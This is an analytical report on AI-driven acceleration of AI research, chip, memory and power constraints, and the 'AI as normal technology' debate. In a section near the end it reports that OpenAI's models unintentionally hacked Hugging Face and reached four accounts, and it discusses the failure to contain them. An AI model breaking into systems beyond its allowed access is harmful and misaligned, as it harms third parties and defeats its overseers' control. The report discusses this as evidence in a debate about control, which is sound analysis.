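Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of its own development, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one input among several. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The argument starts with effective compute, which combines more hardware and better algorithms in one number. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures it between two models by asking how much more computing the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model. If algorithms normally supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, and hardware keeps growing at its old rate, then

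speed-up in algorithmic progress = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1)/s

Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 for this step. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithms improve about sixfold, which makes s, algorithms' share of overall progress, about 0.53. If compute growth stayed the same, algorithms would then have to improve 2.9 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress.

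Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, with algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must become 4 to 9 times as effective to make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Growth in staff and computing used to offset this difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, researchers' labour would have to be about ten times as effective as it would be without AI. This would be like giving each researcher ten days of work time for every calendar day, which would help much more than hiring nine extra people per researcher.

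Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match striking, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

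The result also depends heavily on its inputs. The table repeats the calculation with s at 0.53, without the last step. In the second row, AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in METR's main estimate. The third row uses the same share with the estimate that includes all developers.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed, experiment compute on its old path | Labour needed, experiment compute raised in step with labour |
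|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.9 | 8.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |

The last two columns differ so much because extra computing can account for much of what Cotra's calculation attributes to labour. A tenfold gain is possible, but the public figures also fit a twofold or threefold gain.

### Did extra computing power do part of the work?

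Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that Anthropic probably did raise its experiment compute. When researchers can program many more tests, chips to run them on become more valuable, so a sensible company buys more or moves them from other uses. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but did not rule this out. Tadepalli adopts a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, AI gets 55% of the credit for the part that METR attributes to AI:

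0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44

AI's help to researchers would then explain 44% of the acceleration, extra experiment compute 36%, and other factors the remaining 20%.

This calculation assumes that Anthropic can get more compute at a constant cost. But chips are scarce, and those used for experiments can't be used for training or to serve customers. If the cost of each extra unit rises steeply, Anthropic will have added less compute, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli estimates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute to bring AI's share back to 80%. Only Anthropic knows how much experiment compute it added.

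In Tadepalli's account, AI could still have triggered the speedup, since the extra chips would be less useful without AI to program the experiments. But if experiment compute rose in proportion to labour, the expected sign of self-acceleration is missing, and the pace can keep rising only as long as Anthropic can find more chips.

### The case for compounding

Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, because better models will speed up researchers further, and they will then build the next models sooner. A naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research and r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

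A workforce of AI researchers could grow faster than any human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow 100-fold in months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow as much. The writer Benjamin Todd, cited by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from only about half a year of data that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

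Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence for the compounding view, because METR could see Anthropic's internal forecasts, but it is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### The case for bottlenecks

Some research tasks may be hard to automate. If people must still do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can speed up at most tenfold, however fast AI does the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how this limit could rise. In its equations, better technology makes AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do and shrinks the share that only people can do. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Nobody has good data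 on which tasks will still need people, or for how long.

Other steps take a fixed amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more, although companies can improve a finished model repeatedly without training it again from scratch. Good data may also run short, especially in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from slow experiments.

Computing power for experiments is the most studied bottleneck, and the results conflict. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how readily companies replace labour with computing power when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of computing power, but if it is below 1, more labour cannot do so for long.

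The basic model gives a σ, a measure of how easily computing and employees can substitute for each other, of 2.58. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if the two were good substitutes. The second model counts experiments at the scale of the largest current models. These experiments have become more expensive relative to salaries because the models keep growing, and σ comes out at about zero. In that case, a million AI researchers would add nothing without additional chips.

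The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. It also matters whether small experiments predict what will work in large models, because if they do, AI researchers can learn a lot from tests that use little compute.

Cotra's equal weights correspond to a σ of exactly 1, halfway between these cases, and they weaken the compounding argument. If experiment compute stays fixed, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41%. Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth then becomes φ + λ/2 > 1, which requires an r above 2 instead of above 1. All the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are below 2. The comparison is rough, because the estimates of r do not cleanly separate labour from computing. Still, equal weights make a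 runaway loop less likely, even though they also make AI's current help to researchers look so large. Full automation would still speed up progress, and if computing power kept growing exponentially, the pace would settle at a higher constant rate.

### One step or a continuing climb

METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's average rate of progress before and after October 2025. This comparison can show that progress became faster, but not that it is still accelerating. Anthropic has probably moved onto a steeper version of the same curve, with AI as a major cause. We cannot yet observe whether AI contributes enough to its own development to keep raising the growth rate.

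Another year of data would help. If Anthropic makes as much further progress by October 2027 as used to take it two years, AI will have raised the pace once. If it makes as much as used to take four, without faster growth in staff or experiment compute, the pace will still be rising. Outsiders could tell the two cases apart only if the company published how much computing it uses for experiments.

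## Do power, chips and construction limit AI as physical limits held back earlier technologies?

So far, shortages have mainly made it more expensive to expand AI computing capacity, and buyers of phones and laptops have paid part of the cost. Faster AI research needs more computing power, and by late 2026 AI companies could not buy as many chips as they wanted. Electrical equipment had also been slow to arrive, and voters in dozens of American towns had turned against data centres. The industry's computing capacity still kept growing about as fast as it had since 2024.

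### Signs of a binding limit

A physical limit binds when companies would build more but cannot get the inputs. If such a limit is slowing AI down, input prices should rise, suppliers should take longer to deliver, and installed capacity should grow more slowly, all at the same time. Prices and waiting times go up in any boom, so on their own they show only that growth costs more. Growth also slows when customers lose interest, but then prices fall.

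The third sign is ambiguous so far. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release, and Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for the period since.

Demand for AI chips has outgrown supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting one rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Rental prices normally fall as newer chips offer more performance per dollar.

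### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip requires three scarce inputs: processors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. A factory prints the processors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

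| Component | Share of world supply used by the four largest US AI chip designers, 2025 | Situation in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | About 12% | Newest generations in short supply |
| Advanced packaging | More than 80% | "Extremely tight", according to TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | More than 90% | Shortage expected to last through 2027 |

The component that most limits AI chip production has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a memory maker.

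Packaging supply has since tightened again. TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates collected by Epoch AI. Monthly output should reportedly reach at least 200,000 wafers in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). On these figures, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and would grow about 1.7-fold a year through 2027. Packaging equipment takes about eight months to arrive, and TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% price increase (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

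The strongest price evidence of a limit comes from ordinary computer memory (DRAM). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose only about 4%, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. The price of one standard memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

HBM itself was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because a new generation was late (ICTbusiness, *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, 2026). Analysts expect its price to rise sharply in 2027. The chief executive of the memory company Team Group expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027, and supply to fall short until at least late 2028 (Herbst, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, 2026). A memory seller benefits if customers believe this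 and order early, but Epoch AI also expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

AI companies can outbid other buyers because components are a small part of their spending. The four largest US chip designers paid $52 billion for components in 2025, about 60% of it for memory. Doubling the price of that memory would have added about $31 billion, less than a tenth of the $413 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested that year. Makers of cheap phones and laptops can't absorb higher component prices as easily. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments have fallen by about 20%.

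Wafers may be the next bottleneck. In January 2026, TSMC's managers called them the main constraint on AI, ahead of electricity, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In October, after checking whether its customers had the power and money to use the chips, the company said demand still exceeded supply. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*). But its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

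TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. AI could grow much faster because it started with a small share of the wafers and could take more from phones and PCs. If AI's use of advanced wafers rises by 70% a year, roughly the recent growth in the largest cloud companies' investment, and supply rises by 10%, AI's share would go from 12% in 2025 to 44% in 2028. By 2030, AI would need more of these wafers than the world produces. AI should reach that limit later than this, because TSMC is putting most of its new capacity into advanced wafers and expects to double output of its newest generation in 2027.

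New chip factories take years to build. TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way, and a factory it has just announced in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2028 (张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*). The company raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How many chips does a gigawatt run?

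Companies often describe data centres by their power in gigawatts. One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. To convert this to chips, researchers first subtract the power for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 to 1.4 times what its servers use. With the higher figure, a one-gigawatt site has

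1,000 / 1.4 ≈ 714 megawatts

for servers. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that now serves as the standard unit of AI computing power, draws 700 watts. Its share of the server's other parts brings the total to about 1,275 watts, so the site could run

714,000,000 / 1,275 ≈ 560,000 H100s.

Newer chips do more computing per watt. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts for servers and the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, the one-gigawatt site would match about 845,000 H100s. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100s, or a similar 890,000 per gigawatt.

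Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so such a site costs about $31 billion. About two-thirds of the cost is for computing hardware.

### Waiting for electricity

Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which projected a share of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. To reach that share, their electricity use would have to grow by 13% to 27% a year, far less than the growth in computing power. But American electricity demand had barely grown for more than a decade, and the power industry was not used to building quickly.

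Grid connections, transformers and gas turbines all involve long waits. The same laboratory found that the typical power plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from grid-connection request to completion, up from less than two years for one completed in 2008. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer, which changes the voltage between the grid and a site, at 128 weeks. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for 80 gigawatts, about four years of production at the rate it planned for 2026.

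Queues for power overstate real demand, however, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers" that request power without firm plans to build.

Prices have risen where data centres cluster. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including most of Virginia and Ohio, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $333 for 2027–28, the maximum its rules allowed.

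Waiting for power costs AI companies much more than paying a high price for it. If a one-gigawatt site runs at 70% of capacity and pays $70 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $430 million a year. Its computing hardware costs about $21 billion, or $4.3 billion a year over a five-year life. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined annual cost of hardware and electricity by only 9%, while each month the hardware sits without power wastes about $360 million of its value.

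Some companies generate their own power to avoid the queue for the grid. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. But on-site generation adds to the demand for turbines and burns gas close to people's homes.

Power shortages have delayed individual sites, but there is little sign that they limit the industry. If they did, chips would pile up in warehouses and their prices would fall. TSMC sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and concluded that chips were scarcer than power. TSMC has a reason to say so, because its investors want to hear that demand is strong, but it would also lose a lot of money if it built factories for customers who could not power their chips.

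### Two years for a gigawatt

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, from the first visible clearing of land until the site can draw a gigawatt. It dates these stages from satellite images, permits and company statements. If it has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, so the timings are approximate (Epoch AI).

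Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre by both power and computing capacity. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* explains that the ranking depends on what counts as one site, because some other trackers treat Google's neighbouring campuses as a single cluster. Epoch AI's power estimates are also uncertain, with only about 80% falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024 (Epoch AI), but that pace may soon slow. Epoch AI expects no site to overtake Colossus 2 until October 2027, and expects Meta's Hyperion to be the largest in January 2028, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. At the earlier pace, the largest site would have the equivalent of nearly 6 million by then.

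Some of the largest projects have been delayed. Epoch AI originally expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but now expects it in the second quarter of 2028, although Microsoft may also have changed its plans. If the largest sites were smaller, total computing power would not necessarily be lower, because companies can spread their chips across more sites.

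### Local opposition

In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

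These votes will take time to affect capacity. A gigawatt site that a town blocked in late 2026, before construction began, would not have reached full scale until about the end of 2028. Developers can also move to another town that has power and is willing to host them. Early railways met similar resistance. Landowners and canal companies helped defeat the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825, but Parliament approved a revised route a year later. Local opposition would become a serious limit if whole states adopted restrictions, or if the places with spare power refused new sites.

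### Railways, electricity and fibre

The four largest cloud companies raised their investment from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025. Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI expects AI investment by all companies to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026. The table compares this investment with three earlier building booms. The historical shares are approximate, and the railway figure comes from Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010).

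| Boom | Peak investment per year | Example of build time | What happened to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% of GDP | London to Birmingham line: 5 years | Share prices fell by about two-thirds |
| US electricity, 1920s | About 1% of GDP | Conowingo Dam (0.25 gigawatts): 2 years | Large holding companies failed in the Depression |
| US telecoms, 1990s | Just over 1% of GDP | A national fibre network: 3 years | WorldCom and many others went bankrupt |
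| AI, 2026 | About 3% of US GDP | Gigawatt data centre: 2 years | Not yet known |

The AI figure divides worldwide spending by American GDP, so it overstates how much of the American economy goes to AI. As a share of world output, AI investment is a little under 1%. Even so, relative to the size of the economy, AI investment has probably passed investment in electricity and telecoms, though it remains well below investment in the railways.

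Shortages of iron, copper or glass did not end these booms. The British railway boom ended when interest rates rose and shareholders struggled to pay the instalments they had promised, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre than customers needed because they believed exaggerated forecasts of internet traffic. Where physical networks spread slowly, cost was usually the reason. Only about one in ten American farms had mains electricity in the early 1930s, because power companies doubted that rural customers would pay for the wires.

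AI investment could run into the same trouble. It already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, and in October 2026 Asian chip shares fell sharply on fears about financing and interest rates. Memory makers face a similar risk. They have a long history of building too much after a shortage, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of future overcapacity.

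A collapse in AI investment would leave less behind than the railway and telecoms collapses did. Trains still run on lines built in the 1840s, and fibre laid in the 1990s carried internet traffic for decades. But if AI chips' performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, a dollar spent on them in five years will buy about seven times as much computing power as it does today. Only a data centre's buildings and power connections, about a third of its cost, would keep much of their value.

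### How far can scaling go before 2030?

Earlier forecasts of a limit correctly predicted a slowdown but underestimated how much growth remained. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11-fold a year. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a Georgetown University report also called *AI and Compute*, argued that cost, chip supply and engineering problems made this trend unsustainable. Growth has since slowed, but only to about fivefold a year.

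*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) is the most detailed forecast for 2030. It examines electricity, chips, data and communication delays between chips, and concludes that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4. It predicts that electricity will be the tightest constraint and that single campuses will draw one to five gigawatts by then. The campus forecast looks sound, since Colossus 2 has passed one gigawatt and Microsoft plans more than two for 2028. But memory and wafers have so far been tighter constraints than power.

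The supply of chips has grown quickly enough to match the forecast. In its central estimate, a company could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to one training run. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will pass 100 million in 2027, although no single company will own them all.

The leading AI companies cannot keep growing faster than the chip supply, however. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power. If theirs quadruples every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold, they will get there in three:

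20% × (4 / 2.5)³ ≈ 82%

Once the leading AI companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply. For computing power to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. On its *Trends in AI* page, however, it expects current trends in training to continue through 2030. The two views are compatible for the few years in which the leading companies can still increase their share.

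By the end of 2026, limits on power, chips and construction had raised the cost of AI more than they had slowed its growth. Chip supply probably keeps growth below what customers would pay for, although quarterly additions still grow 2.5-fold a year. This fits the historical pattern, because suppliers are responding to high prices by building more, as railway and power companies did.

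## How well has the view of AI as a normal technology held up since 2023?

Chips and power limit how fast companies can expand AI, but Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and institutions to slow it more. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Most of the economic record since then fits their view, though AI research and mathematics have moved faster than they expected. Their central prediction covers decades, so only part of it can be tested yet.

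"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The essay describes today's AI as a tool, predicts that people can keep control of it for the foreseeable future, and recommends governing it much as societies have governed other powerful technologies. It argues against the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence that acts on its own.

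### Four stages between a model and the economy

The essay distinguishes four stages that people often conflate in public debate. The table combines the essay's definitions with material from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Meaning | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | New methods, such as language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
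| Innovation | Products built on those methods | Trials with professional users | Products need to be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Better models speed up only the first stage directly. The later stages feed back into one another, because developers learn what a product needs from the people who use it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also used trial and error, but they had to do it on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone, and it took them more than two decades.

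Benchmarks measure progress in invention but are a poor measure of how useful AI is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. AI would matter most to legal work if it took over tasks such as preparing court filings, which are the hardest to test because they have no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's large economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did.

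*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* was published in September 2025 to correct misreadings of the thesis. Many readers had warmed to the thesis after GPT-5 disappointed them. The guide calls this reaction strange, because the thesis never depended on AI progress stalling. It predicts slow effects even if models keep improving quickly, so a single weak release or breakthrough should not change anyone's view of it.

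That rules out some of the easiest evidence on both sides. The thesis still implies several claims that events can contradict.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly where errors are costly | Hospitals, courts or airlines hand decisions to new models within a few years |
| Jobs change gradually | Many occupations shrink together within a few years |
| Better models alone bring limited gains | Large benefits arrive without new products or reorganised work |
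| AI does not rapidly improve itself | Progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research |
| Ordinary methods can keep AI under control | Well-run audits, monitoring and access limits fail |

### Hospitals, roads and hurricanes

The essay's evidence on high-stakes work largely predates ChatGPT. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

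Recent industry figures do not show the same delay. In October 2026 the share of American health care businesses using AI was slightly above the national average. Proponents of this view respond that most tasks in a risky field carry little risk. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023, but those answers predate the much better models of 2026. The distinction between risky fields and risky tasks is fair, but it means that figures for a whole industry can't test whether AI spreads slowly in risky tasks. That would require measuring how often doctors let AI decide.

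Self-driving taxis fit the prediction better. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was giving about 10,000 paid rides a week in spring 2023 and about 450,000 by December 2025. At six miles a ride, that is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive. Deployment took a long time, as the essay says, but ridership has since grown steeply.

Weather forecasting is a counterexample to the claim in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. Lives depend on hurricane warnings, yet the US National Hurricane Center adopted AI models about two and a half years after the first ones rivalled conventional forecasts. Forecasters could test the models against each day's weather without putting anyone at risk, and they still issue the official forecast themselves. How safely a model can be tested seems to explain the speed of adoption better than the stakes do.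 The essay's contrast between chess and driving supports this explanation, but its broader claim about safety-critical work does not make the exception clear.

### Better models, similar jobs

The strongest support for the thesis is that the economy has changed little while models have improved. According to METR's trend, the best models could complete software tasks more than ten times as long in spring 2026 as in late 2024. Over the same period, the share of American work hours in which people used AI rose by about half, to 6.3%, and national productivity showed no clear effect.

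One reason may be that models have become more capable much faster than they have become reliable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Most benchmarks don't distinguish between the two. An agent that scores 70% might succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any of the 100. An employer can give the first agent those 70 tasks and keep the other 30 for staff, but somebody has to check all 100 tasks if the second agent does them.

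Narayanan argues that, for now, an AI agent can combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks. This helps explain why firms mostly use AI alongside their staff, though it describes agents as of mid-2026, not a permanent limit.

Employment has also changed gradually. It has weakened for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but not for older workers, and economists dispute how much of the change AI caused. Software engineering is the hardest test of the normal-technology view, because AI now writes most of the code at some companies. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software the engineer can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so even if AI made it instant, each engineer's output would rise by only half if the other tasks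 took as long as before. Demand for software has absorbed larger productivity gains in the past. Narayanan roughly estimates that employment in software has grown about 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, even as each new generation of tools made programmers more productive.

Some of the other examples are weaker, though radiology supports the thesis. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but their number has grown since. Narayanan also cites cash machines, which let American banks open more branches and hire more tellers. But teller employment has fallen by more than a third since 2010 as customers moved to banking by phone, so extra demand protected those jobs only for a while. The 2025 essay reported substantial job losses among translators, while the 2026 keynote called their employment more or less stable. Either is consistent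 with the thesis, which never ruled out severe losses in a few occupations.

Results in mathematics count against the claim that better models alone bring limited gains. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's model solved long-standing problems, mostly from a single prompt, without a new product or a reorganised workplace. In July, Narayanan had described language models as "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Three months later, the exceptions included some of the field's best-known problems. Narayanan had presented his ideas about creativity as hypotheses in the keynote, and the results fit his prediction that AI would keep doing best where a computer can check the answer. Proving a theorem is not an economic effect, but the results show that the later stages can disappear altogether when the answer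 is the finished product.

### From automated tasks to faster research

The essay expected automation to take a gradually larger role in AI research, with no single moment at which AI begins to improve itself. That is still a fair account of events. Its authors' later statement that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement has held up less well, because METR now estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of AI.

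Narayanan addressed the company's figures on automated research in a September 2026 note, before METR's estimate came out. He lists six things that people tend to treat as one: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating whole processes, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. None of them guarantees the next. For instance, some companies shipped software only moderately faster when AI began writing nearly all their code. Individual scientists have likewise become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could slow science further if researchers who rely on the same few models all have similar ideas.

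If METR is right, Anthropic has already reached the fourth item on the list. This does not directly contradict the note, because Narayanan had suspected that it was too early to tell whether AI-led research would suffer from the paradox. But it does remove one point where the chain might have failed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the redacted assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The estimate also measures benchmark scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a poor guide to usefulness.

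### An accidental cyberattack

The claim about control has held up worst over the past year. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving a system only the access it needs. The guide says this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached four accounts. OpenAI had not intended the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers described it as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack.

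People disagreed about what the incident meant. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account of secret "AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading in a post quoted in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). But Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must greatly improve how they test and isolate their models.

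If conventional defences could have stopped the attack, ordinary methods can still work in principle. But a leading AI company failed to contain its own models despite having strong reasons to do so. The incident is therefore evidence that control is not easy, but only weak evidence that it is impossible. The normal-technology thesis depends on control being possible, though much of the reassurance it offers comes from the claim that control is easy.

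### The critics and the replies

The best-known critique is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025 by Scott Alexander and co-authors, several of whom also wrote the scenario "AI 2027". It traces most of the dispute to one disagreement. Alexander and his co-authors expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that today's arguments about its limits no longer apply.

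Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the software. Medical trials, for example, would still take years, and no amount of computing will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast. This reply is strong for medicine and anything that requires a change in the law, but weaker for work done almost entirely on computers, including mathematics, hacking and AI research itself.

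Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about human limits. Their essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so human performance is unlikely to be near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that a team of forecasters can use AI too. They are therefore comparing AI alone with people who use AI. This comparison makes sense for jobs, but it makes the prediction harder to disprove, because every improvement in AI also helps the people using it.

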